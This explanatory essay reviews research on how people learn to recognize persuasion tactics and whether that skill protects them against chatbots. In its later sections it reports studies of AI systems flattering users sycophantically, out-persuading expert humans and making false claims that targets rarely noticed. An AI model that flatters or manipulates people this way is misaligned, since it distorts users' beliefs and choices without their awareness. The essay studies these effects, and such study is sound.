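# How people learn to recognize persuasion tactics, and whether that skill protects them against conversational AI

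## How people learn to recognize persuasion

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about persuaders' aims and tactics, and about how to respond to them. A persuader is anyone who tries to influence another person, called the target. Advertisers, car dealers, fundraisers and fraudsters are all persuaders. A tactic is a particular way of influencing the target, such as flattery, urgency or playing down the alternatives. Most adults have a fair amount of persuasion knowledge. For example, they half expect an estate agent to mention another interested buyer, and they discount the remark. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the skill of recognizing persuasion since at least the 1980s, mostly with television commercials and salespeople.

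A newer question is whether the skill works against conversational AI, meaning chatbots built on large language models. A chatbot can argue a case and adapt it to the user without showing whose interests its advice serves. Researchers disagree about how much the skill people learn from dealing with commercials and salespeople protects them against chatbots, partly because they disagree about what the skill consists of.

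### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

The standard account comes from Friestad and Wright (1994). In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, they argued that theories of persuasion had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders, and they proposed a model of how people develop and use that knowledge. In their model, the person being persuaded plays an active part and has their own goals.

*The Washing Knowledge Model*, by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, briefly summarizes the three kinds of knowledge that a target brings to an encounter: knowledge of the topic, of the persuader and of persuasion itself. A woman trying on a coat in a shop, for example, knows what a wool coat costs and which cuts suit her, that the shop assistant may earn commission, and that shop assistants compliment customers. The assistant, in turn, knows about coats, how to sell and this customer. Critics have faulted work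 on the model for neglecting the persuader's knowledge, which matters more when the persuader can learn about the target during the conversation.

Persuasion knowledge includes knowledge about oneself as well as about marketers. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* uses the term for beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about whether those tactics work and are fair, and about one's own goals and ways of coping with persuasion.

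Each encounter can revise all of this. If the woman gets the coat home and it looks dreadful, she has learned something about coats, that assistant, and compliments in shops. People keep learning through adult life, but they tend to lag behind the persuaders because they learn a tactic by meeting it. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. That literacy does not cover tactics too new to be common.

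### Change of meaning

Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for the point when a person starts to see something as a persuasion tactic. For example, a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat looks wonderful on her, and she takes it as a kind remark from someone with an eye for clothes. A week later, while waiting by the fitting rooms, she hears the same assistant say the same thing in the same tone to three people in a row. She now recognizes the compliment as a tactic, and she will interpret the next one she gets in a shop differently too.

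In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) produced the same shift in a classroom. They started from the finding that asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, 31% of people who first predicted whether they would give three hours to a cancer charity later agreed to do so, compared with 4% of those who were asked without making a prediction. Williams and colleagues suspected that this works because people don't recognize the question as an attempt to influence them.

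In one study, researchers asked some marketing students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later asked all the students how often they had flossed. Students who never got the first question reported flossing 6.4 times. Those who got it with no sponsor named reported 10.0, and those who saw the American Dental Association named as sponsor reported 8.3. Students who saw an invented "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers" named instead reported 1.75. In a separate pretest, other students rated how strongly each version was meant to persuade them, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the version with no sponsor 2.4 and the manufacturers' version 5.9. A parallel question about fatty food had a similar but milder pattern. With no sponsor named, it cut consumption by more than half, and naming a self-interested sponsor removed most of that effect.

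The size of the fall, from 6.4 to 1.75, is hard to believe, because the study relied on self-reports from 205 students and one line of small print seems a weak reason to nearly give up flossing. The direction is more believable, since it held for both behaviors. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues taught people that such questions are persuasion attempts, and the questions then affected their behavior less. So a change of meaning can come from being told about a tactic as well as from being caught out by one.

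People can also overgeneralize what they learn about persuasion. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of how people resist influence, raises the possibility that one bad experience may lead someone to a blanket belief, such as that all advertising is untruthful. Someone who believes this will resist many claims, including true ones.

### From childhood to adulthood

Children first learn to recognize advertisements by their surface features. They can tell television commercials from programmes as early as 4, according to research reviewed in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008). In a 1982 experiment, Levin, Petros and Petrella showed 3- to 5-year-olds ten-second clips in random order and asked which were advertisements. By 5, the children could pick out nearly all the commercials for children's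 products and most of those for adults. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013) points out that television gives children many cues, including jingles, voiceovers, short clips that come in clusters, and in some countries a separator before the break. A child can do well on such a test without knowing what advertising is for.

Children come to understand an advertisement's purpose later, and in two parts. Selling intent means that the advertiser wants people to buy the product. Persuasive intent, which is subtler, means that the advertiser is trying to change what viewers think and want so that they will buy. In *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian schoolchildren aged 4 to 12. Most understood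 the selling intent by age 7 or 8, and 90% did by 11 or 12, but only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds understood the persuasive intent.

*Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (2010) found the same order. Most children recognized advertisements as well as adults did by age 9 or 10, but 12-year-olds still understood both kinds of intent less well than adults. Children take even longer to learn to name tactics, and they learn some before others. For *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011), researchers asked 34 advertisers what they meant to achieve with six popular tactics, then tested whether 209 children aged 8 to 12 could identify those aims. Understanding improved sharply at around age 10. Children understood celebrity endorsement early and product demonstration late, perhaps because a demonstration looks like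 plain information.

Scholars disagree about how well young teenagers recognize and understand advertising. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* cites some studies that found that 12-year-olds have a critical understanding of advertising, and others that found that young teenagers still miss commercial messages on social networks. In *Advertising and Young People’s Critical Reasoning Abilities*, Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022) reviewed 38 articles on ages 6 to 17. They concluded that the ability to reason critically about advertising is still developing in adolescence, and that having more of this ability did not reduce advertising's effect.

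These ages all depend on the medium. Blades and colleagues invented web pages containing 27 advertisements and asked children to point to them. Six-year-olds found just over a quarter, 8-year-olds about half and 10-year-olds about three-quarters. In a second study, in China, the youngest children often said they were guessing, or that they had picked an image because they liked it. Yet every child of 9 or older in that study, and many of the youngest, could explain what advertising is for. They could not apply that knowledge to a format without jingles or ad breaks.

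Adults found all 27 invented advertisements, but the researchers had used adults to check that the advertisements looked real, so the perfect score reflects the materials more than adult skill. Indonesian children had much less experience of the web than British children but did about as well at each age, which casts some doubt on the idea that children learn this skill through exposure.

### How researchers measure it

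There is no standard test of how well people understand persuasion. Nielsen and colleagues, drawing on a 2015 review by Ham, Nelson and Das, distinguish a person's lasting, general understanding of persuasion from the part that is active at a given moment. Someone can have a lot of general understanding without any of it being active. For example, a shopper may know all about flattery and still not think of it while looking in the mirror.

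Questionnaires can test whether people recognize advertising or whether they understand that it is meant to sell, but the wording tends to suggest the answer. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, researchers asked children who had watched a sponsored video whether it contained advertising for fish sticks, and whether someone had made it to get people to buy them. These questions could give a child who had suspected nothing a reason to be suspicious. Even so, the children answered the two questions differently. On a six-point scale, they averaged 4.1 on whether the video contained advertising, close to "yes, maybe", and 3.1 on whether its purpose was to sell, close to "no, maybe".

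Detection tasks, such as pointing at the advertisements on a page, rely less on leading questions. But they prompt people to look for persuasion, which everyday life seldom does, and lucky guesses count as correct answers. Behavior matters most for measuring protection, but it doesn't show why people acted as they did. Students who floss less after seeing a manufacturer's name may have recognized the question as an attempt to persuade them, or it may just have annoyed them.

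Some studies' results differ because the studies define terms differently. Carter and colleagues found that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent, whereas Blades and colleagues found that every child from 9 to 11 did. But Blades and colleagues gave credit for explaining that an advertisement is there to get viewers to buy, which Carter and colleagues would count as understanding selling intent. If so, the two results are close. Verbal tests may also underestimate young children, who may understand more than they can put into words, so Carter and colleagues used pictures as well as discussion.

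Other disagreements are real because the measures capture different effects. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, full disclosure of sponsorship made 15- to 18-year-olds better at recognizing and understanding advertising but did not change their attitudes or intentions to buy. Disclosure would therefore look effective in a study that measured only recognition and ineffective in one that measured only intentions to buy.

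### Notice, infer a motive, respond

Protection is therefore better understood as three steps than as one quantity. First, the target must notice the influence or the tactic behind it (detection). Second, they must conclude that the persuader has its own aim in saying what it says (motive inference). Third, they must respond, and the response counts as resistance if it leaves them less influenced than they would otherwise have been.

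A failure at any step undoes the rest. The children looking at web pages knew about advertisers' motives but didn't notice the advertising. The students who got the bare flossing question noticed it but saw no motive behind it. The teenagers who saw a disclosure recognized the advertising but carried on as before. People also infer motives more readily when the motive is easy to see and their minds are free. Williams and colleagues found that students corrected for a suspect question only when they had mental capacity to spare.

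Friestad and Wright made recognition a condition for everything else. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Isaac and Calder have since argued that people can also respond to hidden persuasion through broad beliefs about how the media work. For example, someone who distrusts everything online can resist a disguised advertisement without detecting it. People who do recognize a tactic can also respond well by going along with it, as when the customer who spots the flattery still buys the coat because she likes it.

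Transfer means using persuasion knowledge gained from one kind of persuader against another, and it succeeds only when all three steps work against the new persuader. For example, someone might notice that a chatbot keeps returning to one brand of mattress and suppose that the brand must be the best. They have detected the repetition, but they are no safer because they took it as a sign of quality. This standard is demanding, but a looser one would count people as protected when they aren't.

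### What changes when the persuader is a chatbot

An advertisement is usually the same for everyone, cannot answer back, and tends to look like an advertisement. A salesperson can answer back and adapt to the customer, but stands in a shop, wears a badge and has an obvious interest in the sale. A chatbot can adapt too, but without these signs that it may be selling something. People mostly use chatbots to get help, and one that fixed a spreadsheet in the morning may recommend a pension in the afternoon. It is also unclear whether the persuader is the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it, or nobody at all. Someone who has spent decades forming beliefs about car dealers can therefore apply very little of that experience to a chatbot.

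A change of format can also affect whether people recognize persuasion. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose hygiene grade is missing from its Yelp page. A reader who knows why businesses leave things out will take the missing grade as a bad sign, while others will take it as a glitch. People who choose a restaurant by conversation may draw on different knowledge. They may also see no gap, since a spoken or typed recommendation has no empty box where the grade should be.

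Evidence up to early 2025 suggested that large language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found essentially no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). But its search ended in May 2025, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single fixed message with no conversation. Results also varied a lot between studies. In an analysis that included model, topic and format together, AI did much better in conversation than with fixed messages. Hölbling and colleagues rightly warn against relying on this analysis, which had only twelve data points and also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4.

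Newer models in live conversation do much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 targets, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three experiments, targets rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics and got paid time to research them. The table gives effects in percentage points (pp), relative to a non-political chat.

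| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points. Restricting the AI to human length and speed closed the gap, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the volume of information it gave, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version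 made 12.

AI also outperformed human persuaders at raising money. In the fourth experiment, the people being persuaded could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3. Five to ten months later, the effect on donations had gone, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable.

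These figures come from paid volunteers typing to strangers with little at stake, and they measure how persuasive the persuader was more than how well targets could resist. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell targets whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or ask them to guess. They had also instructed the models to persuade by supplying information, which few people would call a persuasion tactic (the Dutch children were slow to see product demonstration as one). One result does bear on whether targets noticed false claims. Some persuaders made far more of them than others, but targets' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false, with a correlation of 0.05.

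## The view that the skill carries over to AI

On one view, persuasion knowledge should work against a chatbot because it is knowledge of tactics, whoever uses them. A woman who has learned in shops that compliments help to sell coats can, for the same reason, discount the praise when a chatbot calls her business plan brilliant. Chatbots learned to write from human text, so their flattery, urgency and one-sided evidence look much like people's.

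Friestad and Wright expected people to draw on the same knowledge with many kinds of persuader. Their examples ranged from television commercials to conversations with salespeople, as Nielsen and colleagues point out. They also thought people use this knowledge both as targets and as persuaders. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of course notes on their paper, people switch easily between the two roles and keep their knowledge intact. A father who has told a toddler that all the big children eat peas should recognize the same tactic when a salesman tells him that all his neighbors have solar panels. Switching from a human persuader to an AI looks like a smaller change than switching roles, so the knowledge may carry over there too. Researchers have already applied the model to voice assistants and human-like AI, but that doesn't show that users apply their own knowledge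 to them.

### Forewarning

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments on forewarning, or telling people before a message that someone will try to persuade them. A bare warning contains no counterarguments, so if it makes people harder to persuade, they must be drawing on defenses they already had.

Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, gave undergraduates a message about a new university policy, after warning some of them that it was meant to persuade them. The policy would affect some students directly and others only remotely. Warned students argued back more and had fewer favorable thoughts, mainly when the policy would affect them directly. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, calculated that the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations among the directly affected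 students and by 0.17 among the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary.) The larger figure comes from only 41 students.

Wood and Quinn pooled 17 studies of this kind and found that warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. The effect was modest, since the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of unwarned people. But it was consistent, with a reduction in 16 of the 17 studies. People resisted about as much when they knew only that someone meant to persuade them as when they knew only the topic and the position.

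The conditions made a large difference. In the table, negative numbers mean that warned people moved less toward the message than unwarned people did.

| Condition | Studies | Effect of warning (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic with immediate personal consequences | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic with little personal consequence | 6 | −0.01 |
| Distracting task between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 |
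| Short questionnaire, then a wait of some minutes | 3 | +0.05 |

Neither of the last two figures is reliably different from zero. Warnings seem to work by making people think, so they fail when people have no reason or no chance to think. In two 1977 experiments by Petty and Cacioppo, people heard a warning, wrote down their thoughts and then received the message. They ended up further from its position than people who had heard no message, according to Wood and Quinn, but few people prepare that thoroughly for a conversation with a chatbot.

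Even a successful warning doesn't remove all of the message's effect. In seven studies, people who got both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than people who got neither.

Warnings can also temporarily move people toward the persuader's position. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, this shift was 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.71 when people expected an expert, and there was no shift when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn think that people agree early to avoid feeling gullible later. If so, telling people that they are about to talk to a highly persuasive AI might move them toward its position before the conversation starts. The effect would probably be brief, though, because the shift almost disappeared when researchers said the message was canceled.

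In all these studies, participants received the warning within 15 minutes of the message, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a notice someone read on the day they signed up for a chatbot.

### Inoculation

Inoculation warns people about an argument or tactic and gives them practice with weakened examples so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire borrowed the idea from vaccination in 1961. It matters to the view that the skill carries over to AI because the protection seems to extend to new arguments. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 54 cases, Banas and Rains found that people resisted arguments they had not met in training about as well as those they had. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, calls this "umbrella protection".

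Protection can also spread to new topics. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), researchers inoculated people on one topic and then attacked their attitudes on three others. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their minds less than a control group did, apparently because they argued back more.

Some newer training teaches people to recognize tactics instead of arguments, which is closer to what they would need with a chatbot. Komissarov describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. People who watched the videos got better at identifying manipulative content, but they may or may not have become harder to influence.

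The evidence gets thinner as the test differs more from the training. Dozens of comparisons cover new arguments on a familiar topic, but only three cover new topics. Two of those succeeded, which is a slim basis for a general claim. Komissarov wants to use inoculation to teach people about chatbots, but wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet tested the idea.

It is also unclear why inoculation works, which makes it hard to predict where it will stop working. McGuire's theory gives a central role to threat, the realization that one's position is open to attack. But Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threat. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested messages meant to protect people's New Year's resolutions. The messages produced the intended threat but had no detectable effect on people's attitudes, confidence or intention to keep the resolution.

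### Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, has a different reason for optimism. He thinks people are naturally vigilant, so they don't need to have met a tactic before to resist it. In the paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

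Mercier's argument is evolutionary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If listening did people more harm than good, they would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to where something is, whereas humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything. Mercier thinks humans can rely on others this much because they check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the arguments for it are good, and whether the speaker is well informed and means well. He also cites experiments with trick problems, in which people feel sure of a wrong answer but change their minds quite easily when given a good argument.

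When asked about AI, Mercier said he didn't think people should worry, though he knew little about language models. His main reason was that attention is scarce. The internet already holds more articles than anyone will read, so another thousand written by AI will change few minds. This is a good argument about propaganda articles, but it is much weaker for a chatbot, whose user has asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

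Another of Mercier's points could count against the view. He thinks people are stubborn about mass media partly because they can't argue back, and that they are mostly rational with friends and colleagues, with whom they can exchange arguments. People can also argue with a chatbot, so by this reasoning they should be more open to it than to a newspaper. That openness would be fine if they could tell the chatbot's good claims from its bad ones, but participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had almost no sense of how much of what they were told was false.

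Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. According to Harkness (2020), Mercier himself grants that people's intuitions about trust evolved for dealing with others they knew face to face over a long time. A chatbot has no face and no reputation in a community where people know one another.

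### What chatbots would need to share with human persuaders

Nearly all this evidence concerns human persuaders. It applies to AI only if chatbots share whatever features of human persuaders make the skill work.

The skill can carry over only if an AI's tactics look like the ones people already know. Flattery probably looks much the same from an AI as from a person, and it is common. Komissarov summarizes a study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which sycophantic agreement was the main way that the chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Most adults know about flattery, yet users gave higher ratings to the conversations that carried more of this risk, which would be surprising if they had seen through it. One-sided evidence is harder to spot than flattery,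 whether it comes from a person or an AI, because the target has to know what is missing.

The skill also depends on there being an aim to infer. In the forewarning experiments, the messages were meant to change people's minds. Komissarov argues that a chatbot produces the kind of answers users approve of, without deliberately manipulating anyone, and that the distortion comes from how companies build it. Defenders of the view can reply that users can ask who gains from the advice without attributing motives to software. That question works well for a sponsored recommendation, but less well for a chatbot that agrees with everybody.

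A bigger gap is probably that warned people need an opinion to defend. Wood and Quinn's main results cover only messages that opposed what people already believed, and they concluded that warned people resisted by bolstering those beliefs. But much of what people want from chatbots is advice on questions they haven't made up their minds about, such as which pension to choose, and they may have no belief to bolster. The forewarning studies offer little guidance on such questions.

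People also need spare attention to use this skill. Someone who is filling out a tax return and reading an AI's long replies as fast as they arrive may be much like the distracted participants whom warnings failed to protect.

### Distrust or discernment

Critics of inoculation worry that it makes people more distrustful without making them more discerning. The same worry applies to warnings, and it is more serious if Mercier is right that people today go wrong mainly by rejecting accurate information, for example about vaccines. Training that made people resist everything chatbots say could then leave them worse informed.

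Defenders can answer that the results don't look like blanket distrust. General suspicion would presumably take little effort and extend to unimportant topics, but warnings had no effect on distracted people or on unimportant topics. Inoculated people seem to have resisted by arguing back, which requires engaging somewhat with the message. Knowing about persuasion can also give people a reason to trust someone, since a customer who knows the usual tricks can recognize a seller who isn't using them.

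Komissarov's course explicitly aims to teach discernment. Students decide whether to accept each AI answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Komissarov reports that by the end of the course, they accepted suggestions in areas where they had verified the AI's competence and were more careful when the stakes were higher. These are a teacher's informal observations, and there was no control group.

This answer is only partly convincing, because people can think hard and still think in a biased way. Wood and Quinn found no significant evidence that a warning's effect depended on the strength of the message's arguments. A discerning audience would have resisted weak arguments more than strong ones. They had few studies, so they could have missed a real difference, but the result supports the critics more than the defenders. A better test would give people both honest and manipulative messages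 and see whether they reject only the manipulative ones.

### What this view predicts

If the skill carries over, people should notice flattery or false urgency about as readily in a chatbot as in a person. Those who know the most about human persuasion should also notice the most tactics. They might still miss a tactic that salespeople rarely use, such as overwhelming someone with facts.

Warning people that a chatbot may try to persuade them should make them harder to influence, though not immune. The warning should work best when the decision matters to them and when they have time to think. A short reminder of the chatbot's purpose should work about as well as a briefing on what it will argue. Researchers ran experiments on such warnings in 2026.

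With repeated use, people should become harder to influence, like the shopper who keeps overhearing the same compliment. Komissarov expects this to depend on bad experiences. New users are impressed and trust the chatbot too much. They start to learn when to check its answers after a failure gets them into trouble, such as an invented citation in work they have handed in. On this account, someone whose chatbot flatters them for years without ever embarrassing them would learn very little.

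## The view that AI does not set the skill off

On the opposing view, adults do know about flattery and one-sided evidence, but they don't use this knowledge until they suspect a motive, and chatbots rarely make them suspect one. A woman complimented by a shop assistant can see that the assistant stands to gain, but she has no such reason to think of flattery when a chatbot calls her business plan brilliant.

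### A motive has to come to mind

The main evidence that suspicion comes before people use the skill is about human salespeople. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that customers use what they know about persuasion once they infer that a motive may lie behind a salesperson's behavior. Whether customers infer one depends on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare.

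They tested this with scenes in which a shop assistant flatters a customer. Flattery before the purchase has an obvious motive, but flattery after the customer has decided to buy can no longer help make the sale. Some participants took the customer's role and others looked on. The customer has to keep up a conversation, which leaves less attention for wondering about the shop assistant's motives.

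When the motive was obvious, both groups used their persuasion knowledge to judge the sales assistant. When it was less obvious, the busy customers used that knowledge less, and they thought the assistant more sincere than the onlookers did. So either an obvious motive or some spare attention can be enough to make people use what they know, and they are most exposed to persuasion when both are missing. Chatbot users are often in that position because they see no sign of a sale and have a long reply to read.

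These results concern what people thought of a salesperson, which isn't the same as how far the salesperson influenced them.

### Flattery from a machine

*The Persuasive Power of AI Ingratiation* (Usman, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct test with AI. It included online studies and one live interaction between people and an AI, according to the research group's page, FIU's *ADAM Collaborative*. People accepted the AI's product recommendations more readily when it flattered them. Usman and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to think well of themselves, which makes them want a compliment to be true. A compliment from a machine is also easy to take as an accurate, objective assessment.

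The effect depended on how human the AI seemed. People suspected an ulterior motive more when flattery came from a humanlike AI than when it came from a machinelike one, and this suspicion set off their defenses. The Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict this result, although marketers usually expect a human touch to help sales. The result also limits how far the study supports this view, because today's chatbots make conversation and jokes, and some speak aloud, so they may arouse more suspicion than a plain recommendation engine would. Since the comparison was between two kinds of AI, it suggests that a machine arouses less suspicion than a person but doesn't test that directly.

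In a later experiment, *When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026), 167 people chatted with a brand's AI sales agent that flattered them either a lot or a little. The more flattering agent seemed warmer but less authentic, and both impressions affected what people thought of the brand and whether they meant to buy. The agent's motive may have been easy to guess because it worked for a named brand.

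People seem to enjoy flattery from general-purpose chatbots. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports research in *Science* that found language models were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view. Participants preferred the sycophantic models to franker ones, even when the sycophantic ones gave bad advice. This fits the idea that participants didn't recognize the flattery as a persuasion tactic, but it doesn't prove it, since people can enjoy a compliment they know is empty.

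### How much intent people see in AI

The view depends on people seeing less of a motive in AI than in a human, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four studies with 2,116 people, who read messages that argued against their own views. Within each study, everyone read the same message, and only the supposed author differed. The first study used a message about universal healthcare. People rated the author's intent to persuade at 5.17 if they thought the message came from ChatGPT and 5.59 if they thought it came from another participant. The gap was wider when the human author was supposedly an expert, with 5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for the expert. In both comparisons, people also saw ChatGPT as less biased and more informative.

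Tormala said in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that the team had expected something like this because "people believe AI has no persuasive intent". But people rated ChatGPT's intent to persuade them only slightly lower than a fellow participant's. In the later studies, the human authors were a social media influencer and an advocacy group, which most people would suspect of an agenda anyway.

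Lu and colleagues mostly measured openness. People felt more receptive to the opposing view when it supposedly came from an AI, and they were more willing to share it or, in one study, to look for more information like it. The evidence that they changed their minds was only preliminary. Duhachek worked on both this paper and the flattery paper, so their results aren't fully independent.

### Arguing back

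People may also fail to resist a chatbot that they know disagrees with them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants chatted about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to move each participant toward the opposite of their starting view. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to another participant.

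People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more, and Tomaino thinks this is because they argued less. Someone who argues for morning exercise, for example, has to keep thinking of reasons for it and ends up more convinced. Similarly, the students Petty and Cacioppo warned argued back more and were persuaded less.

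In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind, so they see less point in arguing with something they believe they can't persuade. That belief may well be wrong about chatbots, which tend to agree with their users.

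The researchers tested this explanation in three ways:

- They told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Participants then argued more, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank.
- They gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, with the same result.
- They replaced the conversation with a one-way message that participants couldn't answer, and the AI lost its advantage.

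These checks make the explanation much more convincing than the first comparison alone would. But Tomaino's essay omits the model's name and the size of the effects, and few people have much at stake in when they exercise.

Tomaino's participants could have known that the AI was trying to change their minds and still not bothered to argue. Of the three steps, they failed at responding, whereas the customers in Campbell and Kirmani's research who took late flattery at face value failed at inferring a motive. The remedies may differ too. Pointing out a chatbot's motive would help people who miss it, but people who don't bother to argue might need a reason to think that arguing is worth the trouble.

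An observation from live debates is consistent with Tomaino's result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or GPT-4 and then guessed which one they had faced. Those who thought it was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view. But they may have formed that belief after changing their minds, since people might prefer to think they lost an argument to a machine.

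### Telling people that AI wrote a message

If people resist AI less than they resist a person, a message should persuade them more when they think an AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author. GPT-4o had in fact written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors.

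The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no reliable difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Of the people told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people were a partial exception, and reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

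Other studies of one-way messages found either no effect or a penalty for AI. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 774 readers' ratings of texts with an AI label and texts with no source, and found no significant difference in trust, interest or willingness to act on the information. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they thought came from a human expert. In another experiment, the penalty was minimal when the messages suited the reader's personality. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, research on corrections of health misinformation also found a penalty, which strong arguments partly offset.

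Gallegos and colleagues' result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI labels will protect people. As this view predicts, learning that an AI wrote a message didn't put readers on their guard. But the human label didn't either, perhaps because readers had little reason to suspect a policy expert. If nobody was using their persuasion knowledge, all three groups would have moved by about the same amount. Comparing the AI with a lobbyist would have been a harder test. Few people had firm opinions on the topics, so most readers also had little to defend.

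Readers also can't infer a motive from an AI label alone, because it identifies the author but not who benefits. With a "Sponsored" label in a chatbot's shopping results, they at least know that someone paid.

### Whether the results can be reconciled

Tomaino's findings are easy to reconcile with those of Gallegos and colleagues, whose readers couldn't answer the message. Tomaino found that AI lost its advantage when people couldn't answer. If AI gains from people's reluctance to argue, a label on a one-way message shouldn't matter much.

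Tomaino's findings are harder to reconcile with two other experiments that used live conversation. In both, people described a dubious belief they held, and a model then argued against it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) covered conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) covered conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

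| Experiment | Model | What people did | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | GPT-4o | Read one message about a policy | No reliable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chatted for two rounds about a dubious belief | No reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Chatted for three rounds about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | People moved less than with a human label |
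| Tomaino | Unnamed language model | Chatted about a matter of opinion | People moved more than with a human label |

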